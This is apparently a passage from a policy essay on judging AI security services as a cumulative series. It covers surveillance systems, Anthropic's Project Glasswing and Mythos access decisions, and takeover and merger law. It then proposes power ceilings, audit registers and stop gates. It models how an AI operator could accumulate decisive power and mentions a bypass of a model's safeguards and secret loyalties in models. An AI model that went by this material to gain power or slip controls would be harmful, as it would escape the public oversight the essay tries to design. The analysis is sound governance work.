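The digital rights group Secure Justice counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021. Ninety of them left in August 2026, four times as many as in July. These departures partly contradict the idea that nobody can dismantle a fragmented system, but they represent under 4 percent of 6,000 communities. Even at August's pace of about three a day, the rest would take more than five years to leave.

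Towns also have an incentive to stay. A town with 30 cameras that cancels its contract loses access to everyone else's but reduces the national total by less than 0.05%, and cameras elsewhere still photograph its residents. The travelers who gave up the train to Ithaca were in a similar position, because each person's choice barely affected the outcome.

A state can act for many towns at once. In late August and early September 2026, the governments of Texas and Florida significantly restricted the use of Flock, according to *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (Smalley, 2026). It also helps that Flock cannot force a customer to stay. A police department that cancels loses a useful tool but can still do its job.

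### A payment system and a fraud detector

Sania and colleagues describe Sfera as a modernization project, introduced to let Moscow metro riders pay with their faces. The operators ran a pilot and published the results. A reviewer who asked only whether it would speed up payment might have found nothing wrong. But Sfera also draws on databases from public services, local administration and the passport system, and its developers trained the facial recognition partly on data from an app for exposing people's personal details. By 2022, police had used Sfera to identify and detain 141 Moscow residents for taking part in protests. Many past protesters said police arrested them shortly before major holidays, when no protest was planned.

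A 2022 Russian law restricts how organizations handle, keep and transfer biometric data, but it exempts intelligence, national security and law enforcement. The restrictions that apply when a biometric system is used to collect fares therefore don't apply when the police use the same system to find a protester.

Amsterdam's welfare department built SlimmeCheck to flag applications that might be fraudulent. When the city and outside evaluators tested it, it was more likely to wrongly flag people who weren't Dutch citizens or who had non-Western nationalities. After a series of bias audits, the city dropped the tool, citing data that it did worse than the existing process. Sania and colleagues suggest that governments set pass marks before a pilot begins, so that officials can abandon a project without losing face.

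Amsterdam's decision is good evidence that testing can stop an AI system before people depend on it. It's weaker evidence that a city would notice a dangerous combination, because SlimmeCheck failed at the task it was built for, and step review is good at catching such failures. It's harder to catch a system that works as its makers promised and becomes dangerous when somebody connects it to something else, as Sfera apparently did. Moscow's protesters also faced a government that wanted the combination, so a more thorough review might have changed nothing.

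### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic began a program that resembles Drexler's early deployment of security services more closely than anything before it. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic would let selected organizations use the model to repair critical software before others built something similar, but would not release it generally. Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation were among the first to get access.

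The program then changed in steps, and different parties decided them.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | About 50 organizations get Mythos Preview | Anthropic, in talks with US officials |
| Late April | Plan to add about 70 companies meets opposition | White House |
| June 2 | About 150 more organizations may join, from over 15 countries | Anthropic, after working with partners and the US government |
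| June 12 | Access to the newer Mythos 5 stops | US government |
| June 26 | Some US organizations get Mythos 5 back | US government |
| June 30 | Export controls end | US government |
| October 6 | Security teams can apply for three tiers of access | Anthropic, with the US government reviewing the top tier |

When the White House objected in April, officials were worried about security, according to The Decoder, and also worried that more users would leave less computing power for the government's own use of the model. Anthropic denied that computing power was a constraint.

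The first partners agreed to use the model for defensive work and to share what they learned with one another as far as they could. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets the current terms and moves existing Glasswing members to the top tier, which allows up to 25 approved users in each organization and requires background checks and managed devices. In every tier, Anthropic bans extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and the mass destruction of data. Most users must let the company keep records of their use to look for abuse. An organization needs a separate approval for each service it wants to build on the program and sell. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a violation.

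Anthropic thus reviews its customers one application at a time, but unlike the five regulators in the earlier example, it sees all the applications. It also learns a great deal about the world's software. *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (May 2026) reports that Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, of which 75 had been patched. It had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them. That left roughly 1,280 serious flaws that Anthropic knew about and had not seen anyone fix, although it thought it had probably missed some patches. Its partners had found more than 10,000 others, mostly in their own software.

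A list of unrepaired flaws is as useful to an attacker as to a defender. Anthropic's list is long for an innocent reason. Many maintainers are volunteers, they take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and some have asked the company to slow down. Six outside security firms help check that the flaws are real. None of this work requires anyone to decide how many unrepaired flaws one company should know about.

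Still, Glasswing probably gives Anthropic less power over others than its scale suggests. Every patch makes software harder for everyone, including Anthropic, to attack, so the list loses value as the program succeeds. The partners scan and repair their own code, and the program gives Anthropic no authority to change it.

Anthropic's more lasting influence comes from deciding who gets protected first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of the 150 organizations added in June, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. A hospital network that can't join has to wait for others' patches or use a weaker model. But competitors also limit this influence. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* reports that OpenAI offered a less capable model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to thousands of vetted defenders.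 Anthropic itself expected in June that many companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months.

The US government has tried to build a review process around such models. The June 2 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) invites developers to give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer then choose those partners together. Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. It also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding flaws and distributing patches. The clearinghouse could give officials an overall picture of the flaws, but it would not show them how much power the companies that find those flaws have.

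Outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone reviews the separately approved deployments as a whole. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the voluntary framework covers only closed models, whose developers don't publish them for others to run, and that various officials will conduct the reviews instead of a single office. The White House did not plan to publish the framework. The officials could pool what they know about a developer, or each could assume that another was keeping track.

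The June suspension shows that Anthropic is far from able to defy a government. On June 9, it released one model in two forms. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut everybody off that evening. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic tested several weaker models and found that they could identify the same flaws.

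The government could therefore stop the operator with one letter, an ability a country should want. But it used that ability to address a single weakness in a single model, and did not consider Glasswing as a whole. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a process set out in law. Partners abroad had even less say. The government at first allowed Mythos 5 to return only for a set of US organizations.

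### Contracts for any lawful use

Some customers want much broader permission than Anthropic's security program gives. A blanket-use contract lets a customer use an AI system for anything the law allows, so one approval covers every later use, including combinations nobody had thought of at signing.

The US Defense Department sought such terms from Anthropic in early 2026. Anthropic wanted to keep exclusions for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the talks failed. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk to national security (AI Law Wiki, 2026).

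The department reasonably argued that voters can replace a government but not a software company, so it is odd for the company to decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. A supplier that can veto military operations also holds power that nobody voted to give it. But a contract limited only by the law expands without another signature if a legislature later permits more. Legislators also write rules with existing tools in mind, so much of what a new AI system can do may be legal only because no one has considered it. A reviewer can't add up the services in the package, because the contract doesn't list them.

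The Pentagon's refusal to work with Anthropic was piecemeal too. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported in April that other agencies wanted to use Mythos, the company's new model, and that officials were discussing terms. By the end of the month, the National Security Agency was using Mythos while the Pentagon, its parent department, fought Anthropic in court, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on White House plans to bring the company back. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) described agencies looking for exceptions to the Pentagon's decision. Much like the five regulators, each agency had its own job and could see what the model would add. If a country refuses an operator in one department but approves it in the others, the refusal may have little effect on the package.

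### Models that never leave the company

Step review begins when somebody applies, and a developer that keeps its most capable model for its own staff may never have to. The 30-day review in the June executive order comes before a release to trusted partners, so without such a release the voluntary process never begins. Officials have also encouraged companies to submit models close to public release instead of early versions. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on incident reporting, the framework has no process for companies to tell the public about real-world harm that a model causes before its release.

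Mythos Preview came close to being such a model. Before announcing Glasswing, Anthropic spent a few weeks using the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It did not plan to release the model generally, and said it needed safeguards that block the most dangerous outputs before offering models of that class widely. Anthropic chose to share the model with partners, but the June order does not require other companies to do the same.

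Holding a dangerous model back protects the public from people who would misuse it, but it also strengthens the developer relative to its potential opponents. The developer can still use the model to write software, do research and find flaws in other people's systems, while everyone else has to use weaker models. Stricter release rules could make this imbalance worse by giving a company more reason to keep its best model to itself.

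The company in the five-service example needed permits because its services acted on other people's computers, laboratories and borders. Using a model internally gives a company no legal right to do that, but it can make the company far more capable before it applies for its first permit. A regulator who judges that application on its merits would see only the service being proposed.

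## Rules that judge the series instead of the step

Investors have taken over companies a few shares at a time, companies have bought their competitors one by one, and builders have split up projects to avoid environmental impact studies. Lawmakers in all three fields responded by requiring someone to add the steps together. They had to decide what to add up, where to set the limit, and what happens when someone reaches it. Anyone designing series review for AI services faces the same decisions.

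### Buying a company a few shares at a time

In Britain, anyone who acquires 30 percent or more of the votes in a listed company must offer to buy all the remaining shares for cash. Wedlake Bell's *Navigating the Takeover Code* adds that a holder who already has between 30 and 50 percent must make the same offer after buying any more. Buying gradually doesn't avoid the obligation, because Rule 9.1 of the Takeover Code applies "whether by a series of transactions over a period of time or not," as quoted in *UK: the Takeover Code (Concert Parties) Regulations 2008*. The code has the force of law, and Slaughter and May's *A Guide to Takeovers in the United Kingdom* (2026) says that people must observe its spirit as well as its wording.

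The rule doesn't forbid anyone to take control of a company. It gives the other shareholders a chance to leave when control changes hands.

It also covers increases that the holder did nothing to cause. The Takeover Panel's *Dual Class Share Structures, IPOs and Share Buybacks* (2025), which explains changes in force since February 2026, gives an example. A company has 40 ordinary shares with one vote each, and its founder holds six special shares with ten votes each. An investor with 15 ordinary shares has 15 of the 100 votes. When the founder retires, the special shares become ordinary ones. The total falls to 46 votes, and the investor's share rises to about 33 percent. The Panel treats this as an acquisition, though it normally excuses an investor who had no reason to expect the change.

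An AI operator's relative strength can rise in the same way. If an operator is 0.8 times as strong as everyone else combined, and everyone else then loses a quarter of their strength, the ratio rises to 1.07 even though the operator has received no new permits. A body that recalculates only when somebody applies for a permit would miss this. It would be a mistake to excuse the operator as an innocent bystander, because decisive power is equally dangerous to others however the operator came by it. The Panel also excuses a holder who sells enough shares to drop back below the threshold, and that remedy fits better.

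Australia sets its line at 20 percent because, according to its corporate regulator, ASIC, effective control of a company may pass to someone who holds well under half of the votes. But ASIC's *Regulatory Guide 6* (2026) describes an exception for creeping acquisitions. Someone who has held at least 19 percent for six months may go up to 3 percentage points above the level they held six months earlier. A holder who starts at 20 percent and uses the full allowance every time can reach 50 percent in five years.

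This rule limits how fast a buyer can gain control but not how much it can eventually gain. According to ASIC, its purpose is to make control change slowly enough for the people affected to make informed decisions, so it depends on the buyer disclosing each stage. Shareholders who object can sell their shares, but people who object to an AI operator's growth have no similar way to leave. Slowing the operator down therefore helps them only if somebody can also stop it.

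Shares that a buyer acquired under any other exception in the previous six months count toward the 3-point limit, and ASIC refuses to waive this rule. By contrast, each of the five bodies in the five-service example counts only the permits it granted itself.

An investor can avoid making an offer by stopping at 29.9 percent, or by arranging for friends to hold the rest. Britain therefore adds together the holdings of people who act in concert. A&O Shearman's *UK Takeover Panel extends concert party rules to funds and their investors* explains that the Panel presumes certain groups are cooperating, so it doesn't have to find a written agreement. Investors can also build an interest through derivatives, contracts whose value follows the price of a share. Clayton Utz's *Closing the hidden ownership gap* describes proposed Australian reforms that would require more disclosure of these positions.

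### Buying companies one after another

A company can also come to dominate a market by buying many small competitors, none of them important enough to block. The National Law Review reports that under Guideline 8 of the 2023 US merger guidelines, "the agencies may examine the whole series" when a merger is part of one. An article on JD Supra, also quoting the guidelines, reports that the agencies will consider individual acquisitions in light of the "cumulative effect" of a company's pattern of deals.

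The guidelines describe how the two enforcement agencies intend to work, but they don't bind the courts. The Trump administration kept them, but Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025) found it unclear whether the agencies would use the newer theories or whether judges would accept them. *The 2023 Merger Guidelines and High-Tech Merger Enforcement* (Snyder, 2026) examined high tech, the sector that did most to prompt the revision, and its subtitle calls the outcome "a null result". The agencies also have trouble getting information. *After Overhaul Nixed, FTC, DOJ Mull New Merger Rulemaking* (Koenig, 2026) reports that a federal judge in Texas struck down their new notification form, leaving them with a half-century-old one that they consider insufficient. They may therefore not learn of a series of mergers that the guidelines would let them examine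 as a whole.

Since January 2026, Australia has required companies to notify its competition authority, the ACCC, of acquisitions above certain sizes, and two of the tests add up deals over three years. The first applies if the merging companies together have at least A$200 million in Australian revenue and the acquisitions add up to at least A$50 million, according to the ACCC's *About thresholds and exemptions*. The second applies to buyers with at least A$500 million in revenue and lowers the cumulative figure to A$10 million, according to K&L Gates' *Australia's New Merger Clearance Regime* (2026).

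Suppose such a buyer acquires a series of small rivals, each with revenue of A$2.5 million. The fourth brings the total to A$10 million, so the buyer must notify the ACCC. But the count excludes targets with revenue below A$2 million, according to HWL Ebsworth, an Australian law firm. The buyer could therefore acquire 20 rivals with revenue of A$1.9 million each, or A$38 million in total, without triggering this test. It can also stay below the threshold by waiting until old deals drop out of the three-year window.

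Both cumulative tests count only deals that involve the same or substitutable goods or services, and Grime and Lukic (2026), in *Merger Control 2026*, warn that it is hard to tell which those are. This limit suits competition law, because a company gains power over prices by buying the firms its customers could have turned to instead. It would not work for AI services, because monitoring and disconnection are complements rather than substitutes. Under a rule copied from Australia, nobody would add the company's five services together. The American wording, which JD Supra quotes as covering "the same or related business lines," comes closer to including them all.

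### Building a railway in sections

European environmental lawyers call this problem salami slicing, a term borrowed from politics. Under the EU's Environmental Impact Assessment Directive, authorities must study a project likely to have significant effects on the environment before they allow it. In many categories, governments may exempt projects below a certain size from this requirement, which gives developers a reason to keep their projects small.

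In 1999, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Ireland over thresholds of this kind. Ireland had set one for peat extraction, and no peat project had ever been assessed, even though machines had greatly intensified the digging and bogs were disappearing. The court held that a country may not set thresholds that ignore the cumulative effect of projects, and that nobody may defeat the directive's purpose by splitting a project up. In a 2004 case, Spain argued that about 13 kilometers of track on the line between Valencia and Tarragona didn't count as a long-distance railway. The court replied that, on this reasoning, any country could escape the directive by building long lines in short sections.

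An authority still has to recognize that two applications belong together. This is easy if a railway company applies for adjoining sections in the same year, but much harder if two companies apply five years apart, one for a warehouse and the other for the road that will make it profitable.

American law has moved the other way. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the effects of major projects they carry out or approve. For most of the act's history, government-wide regulations also required them to consider actions that were "individually minor but collectively significant". The White House withdrew those regulations in 2025. That May, the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a planned 88-mile railway to carry oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal board that approved the line had written a report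 of more than 3,600 pages, but a lower court found it inadequate because the board hadn't fully studied the extra drilling the railway would encourage or the refining of the oil it would carry.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision, holding that the board could limit its review to the railway because the drilling and refining were separate projects over which it had no authority. Under the ruling, an agency must still consider a project's own effects if they appear later or far away, such as runoff that harms fish downstream. But judges should defer to the agency's decision about how far its review should extend.

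The Court's practical reason was that if an agency has to study everything its decision might lead to, opponents can always find something it left out, and years of litigation may end a useful project. For the five-service company, though, the same principle would let the telecommunications regulator ignore the monitoring service, because another agency regulates it. If each agency may disregard whatever lies outside its authority, some other body has to be responsible for the combined effect.

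Environmental assessment can also achieve less than the other two kinds of law. Justice Brett Kavanaugh called the American act "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". An agency that has properly studied the damage may still approve the project.

### A design for AI security services

The allied countries in the five-service example would need six things to judge the company's package as a whole, and different people should be responsible for them.

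| Part | Who runs it | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Register of what each operator controls | An audit office that reports to the legislature | Permits, owners, suppliers and data links |
| Ceiling on the total | The legislature sets it and the audit office measures against it | The operator's strength relative to everyone else's |
| Vote on the whole package | The legislature | What the services do together, and which other packages are possible |
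| Expiry dates | The legislature sets them and each regulator enforces its own | Whether the threat remains, and who could take over the service |
| Separate operators for detection and enforcement | Licensing bodies, with a court that authorizes enforcement | Who owns and supplies each operator, and what data passes between them |
| Tested withdrawal | Every agency that relies on a service | How long the agency can cope without it |

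Besides permits, the audit office's register would have to record who owns each operator, whose AI model it runs on, where its alerts go and which powers it can use in an emergency without asking anyone. Nobody can foresee every chain of later permissions, but the office can record what existing rules already let an operator obtain in one more step. The office would also need the power to demand information even when nobody has applied for anything, because a company's internal use of its own models requires no permit and a contract that allows any lawful use doesn't list the services it covers.

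The ceiling has to cover every kind of service, and allied countries have to share one, because ten national ceilings would fail for the same reason as five agencies' separate ones. An operator's relative strength is hard to measure. To estimate it, the audit office could run exercises in which one team plays the operator, with exactly the permissions it holds, while another team tries to resist it. The legislature could also ban particular combinations of permissions, such as permission to both monitor a computing site and disconnect it. Such a ban is easy to check and leaves little to argue about, but it covers only the combinations someone anticipated.

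When an application would take an operator over the ceiling, the legislature votes on everything the operator would then hold. Takeover law is a useful model for deciding who should take part. When a British company buys back its own shares, the remaining holders' percentages rise, which may take a director past 30 percent. Under the Takeover Panel's *Instrument 2025/1* (2025), the Panel will normally waive the resulting duty to make an offer only if independent shareholders approve beforehand. The waiver also caps the director's percentage. By analogy, agencies that depend on the operator should give evidence but have no vote, and approval should cover only the listed services.

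If members must approve or reject a package as a whole, the company could get its drones approved by bundling them with its patches for hospital software, which few members would vote to stop. Members need to be able to propose smaller packages, or the same package with a different operator for one of the services. Foreign governments whose computers the company could disconnect should have a hearing, but not a veto.

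Expiry dates put the burden on whoever wants the power to continue. The British waiver for buybacks lapses when the shareholders' permission for the buyback does, even if the company never bought a share. For AI services, all the permits in a package should come up for renewal together, in a single vote. If they expire one at a time, each regulator will find that its service is indispensable because the others rely on it. A country can't switch off five services on the same day, so any withdrawal should happen in stages. Expiry fails when renewal becomes routine, or when no one else is ready to take over and the legislature has to choose between renewing and having no protection.

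Separating detection from enforcement breaks up the most dangerous pair of services. One operator monitors computing sites and reports suspected violations to a court, and a second disconnects a site if the court agrees. Some threats spread too fast to wait for a ruling, so the law could let the second operator isolate a machine for an hour without one. The machine then reconnects automatically unless the court objects. The separation gives little protection if both operators use the same supplier's model, or if an official later connects the two operators to save time.

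To test whether it can manage without the company's patching, an agency could suspend it in one region for a week each year and rely on its own engineers or a second supplier. A week is about 2 percent of a year, so the drill sacrifices little protection as long as attackers don't know the date. Agencies will be tempted to make the test easy, and even a hard test would show only that the country can cope, not that the operator will obey when told to stop.

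In *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, Ahn (2026) addresses the operator's obedience with a design for stopping AI systems. An independently governed monitor watches the system, every action with outside consequences must pass through a gate, and a stopped system can't restart until an accountable person authorizes it. Ahn presents this as a concept and reports no working version.

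### Where a ceiling stops the twenty steps

On the 20-step path, the operator starts half as strong as everyone else combined and gains 10 percent with each approval. Suppose the ceiling is even odds, meaning that no operator may become stronger than everyone else combined. After seven steps, the operator's relative strength r is 0.97 and its chance of prevailing is 49 percent. The eighth step would raise r to 1.07, so the application triggers a package vote. If the legislature refuses, the operator's chance stays at 49 percent instead of reaching 92 percent after all 20 steps.

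Even odds is far too high a limit, since hardly anyone would accept a company with a 49 percent chance of defeating the rest of the world. It is technically convenient, though, because when r is 1 the contest formula gives a 50 percent chance of prevailing whatever the value of m, the number that sets how much an advantage counts. A legislature that sets its ceiling as a relative strength therefore doesn't have to estimate m, even if it chooses a lower ceiling, such as an r of 0.3.

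A rule that judges the series still depends on an estimate of r. Suppose the audit office underestimates the operator's strength by a fifth, perhaps because it missed a data link between two services. It then believes that r is 0.94 after nine steps, when the true figure is 1.18, and lets all nine through.

| Share of the operator's strength that the office counts | Last step that passes under the ceiling | Operator's true chance of prevailing |
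|---|---|---|
| All of it | 7 | 49% |
| Four-fifths | 9 | 58% |
| Half | 14 | 78% |

Underestimating the operator's strength by a fifth therefore makes the ceiling take effect two steps late. That is tolerable, and much better than having no ceiling, but underestimating that strength by half makes the ceiling close to useless. Overestimating everyone else's ability to resist has the same effect.

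The legislature can allow for error by setting the ceiling lower. If it expects the office to miss up to a fifth of the operator's strength, it can require a vote once measured strength reaches 0.8 instead of 1. The operator then stops after step seven even if the office does miss a fifth. But if the office's figures are accurate, the operator stops after step four, and the lower ceiling holds up three services that the original would have allowed. Better measurement is worth paying for because it lets the legislature set the ceiling closer to 1.

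Real steps vary in size, and a permit that completes a dangerous combination could raise r from well below the ceiling to well above it. The office therefore can't rely on seeing r approach the ceiling gradually, and has to estimate what a service would add before the operator receives it.

### Recent proposals

Researchers have suggested several of these parts separately. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that some AI systems now have so much influence that policymakers should treat them as a fourth kind of actor in society, beside people, states and enterprises. It proposes checks and balances adapted from the American constitution. Authority given to AI systems would expire unless renewed, as emergency powers are supposed to, and independent boards could revoke it earlier. Communities could refuse an AI system after studying its likely effects. The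 state would also maintain its own AI infrastructure so that it didn't depend entirely on companies.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues come close to series review when they propose continuous monitoring of how power is distributed, with thresholds that trigger intervention. They suggest measures such as market concentration but don't say what level is too high, which is the hardest part. Treating the AI system as the actor may also misdirect attention, because the five-service company could hold a dangerous package while running five modest systems, none of which would look like a center of power. They also warn that their plan could become "governance theater," in which committees multiply and nobody decides anything.

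Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, and that developers share their strongest capabilities with several independent parties so that no small group has exclusive access. 80,000 Hours lists related measures:

- Governments and AI companies would write their contracts so that neither side gains too much influence.
- Legislators and auditors would get access to capabilities that are too dangerous to release widely.
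- Companies would build data centers in democracies outside the United States.
- Auditors would check models for secret loyalties, and whistleblowers would get stronger protection.

Several of these measures make other people stronger, which lowers r just as well as limiting the operator does. Suppose that after step seven, shared access makes everyone else 25 percent stronger. The operator's relative strength falls from 0.97 to 0.78, and the country could approve two more services without breaching the same ceiling. A government that wants one company to provide more protection can therefore offset the company's added power by strengthening its potential opponents. But a capability that helps people resist an operator may also help some of them attack others.

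Drexler's *Security without Dystopia* (2024) applies *structured transparency* to security monitoring. Structured transparency aims to let people use sensitive information for an agreed purpose without letting them misuse it, and an earlier research paper, *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, gave the idea a general framework. In Drexler's proposal, AI systems search detailed data inside a sealed environment but can report only specific threats. Human investigators get a limited number of narrow queries, and strong evidence gives them broader access, much as a subpoena would. Overseers can revoke permissions, and sensitive actions need the agreement of several parties who each hold part of a key.

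Drexler points out that hostile states have accepted arrangements like this before. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections of missile sites and to flights over each other's military facilities, with limits on how often the planes flew and what their cameras could capture.

A query limit reduces the power that monitoring gives an operator. An agency with 100 queries a month can follow up 100 alarms, but it can't watch a million people. In the five-service example, the monitoring company could report that a particular site had broken the rules without learning anything usable about the other sites. Drexler acknowledges that large systems of this kind would be complex, could fail and would need to earn trust. Somebody also has to decide how many queries to allow and what counts as strong evidence, and after an attack that person will come under heavy pressure to allow more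 queries and accept weaker evidence.

### Objections

#### Threats won't wait for a vote

A package vote takes time, and AI threats may develop faster than a legislature can act. If the vote on the eighth service takes six months, and the danger that the service would prevent has a 2 percent chance of striking in any year, the delay adds 1 percentage point of risk. The service would add 4.8 points to the operator's chance of winning a fight. If there is a one in five chance that the operator would ever start one, approving the service adds about 1 point to the chance that the operator starts a fight and wins. On these invented numbers, neither risk clearly outweighs the other, though the operator's extra power would last as long as the permit, while the delay would end after six months.

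Series review needn't slow down most applications, since the first seven go through ordinary review with one added calculation. A regulator could also permit an urgent service for 90 days, without renewal, while the legislature considers it. The permit should lapse automatically by law, as a Roman dictator's term did.

The best reply is that the ceiling limits how much one operator holds, not how much protection a country has. If the company can't have the eighth service, the country can give it to another operator, though this would probably cost more and work less smoothly. If only one company can provide the service, the country has to choose between safety from the threat and safety from the operator, and a legislature should make that choice openly.

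#### An operator can hide behind front companies

If the company splits its package among five subsidiaries with independent boards, a register that lists each subsidiary separately will show five small operators. On the earlier figures, each has about a 3 percent chance of prevailing on its own, but together they have a 92 percent chance.

The audit office could follow the takeover rules by counting operators that act in concert as one, and by presuming that certain operators do so. Shared ownership, a shared base model or an automatic data link could each create the presumption, and the operators could rebut it by showing that they can refuse one another. Withdrawal tests would provide evidence. If switching off one company's systems also stops another's, the audit office should count the two companies as one.

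This will catch some innocent companies that merely rent computers from the same cloud provider, and they will have to spend money proving their independence. It will also miss some guilty ones, particularly if the link is a secret loyalty inside a model or a private understanding between two executives. An audit office could spare small AI services a full review, but it should still count them. Australia's exclusion for targets under A$2 million is a sensible way to save paperwork, but it lets a patient buyer acquire many small companies unnoticed.

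#### Ceilings tend to rise

A legislature can raise a ceiling it has set, and it will be most tempted to do so when an operator has just reached the ceiling with a popular service. If it raises the ceiling by 5 percentage points every time, the ceiling never stops the operator on the 20-step path, because each step adds less than 5 points.

A government can change even an established rule in a crisis. In November 2008, Britain modified its 30 percent rule for the banks its government had invested in. There may have been good reasons for this, as there usually are for such changes.

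The law could require a larger majority to raise the ceiling than to apply it, and delay any increase until after the next election. An approved exception should cover only one package and leave the ceiling unchanged for everyone else. The operator's next application should trigger another vote, just as every purchase between 30 and 50 percent triggers the British duty again. A determined majority could still raise the ceiling, but it would have to vote for the increase openly, and a higher ceiling is harder to defend in public than one more useful service.

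#### The registrar may become powerful

Spies would want the information held by an audit office that knows what every operator can do, who supplies it, and how long each agency could survive without that operator. The office could also help a favored company by understating its strength, or ruin another by exaggerating it. 80,000 Hours raises the broader concern that more government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

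The office should therefore only measure and publish. It shouldn't run services, issue permits or cancel them. A second office, answerable to the opposition or to an allied country, could repeat the calculations from the same data. Structured transparency could protect the data by letting the public see each operator's total while keeping the details of weak points sealed.

Drexler's divided keys would help here. Suppose opening the sealed details requires three of five key holders, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of being corrupt. The chance that at least three are corrupt is about 0.9 percent, compared with 10 percent if one person holds the only key. Blocking a legitimate request would also take three corrupt key holders. The calculation assumes that the key holders are independent, so a single president or party shouldn't appoint them all.

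These safeguards work against a corrupt registrar, and reasonably well against an ambitious company. They are much weaker when the operator is the government and the same party controls the legislature, the audit office and the courts. Hungary's government had the votes to change any rule that got in its way, and could have raised a ceiling in the same way.
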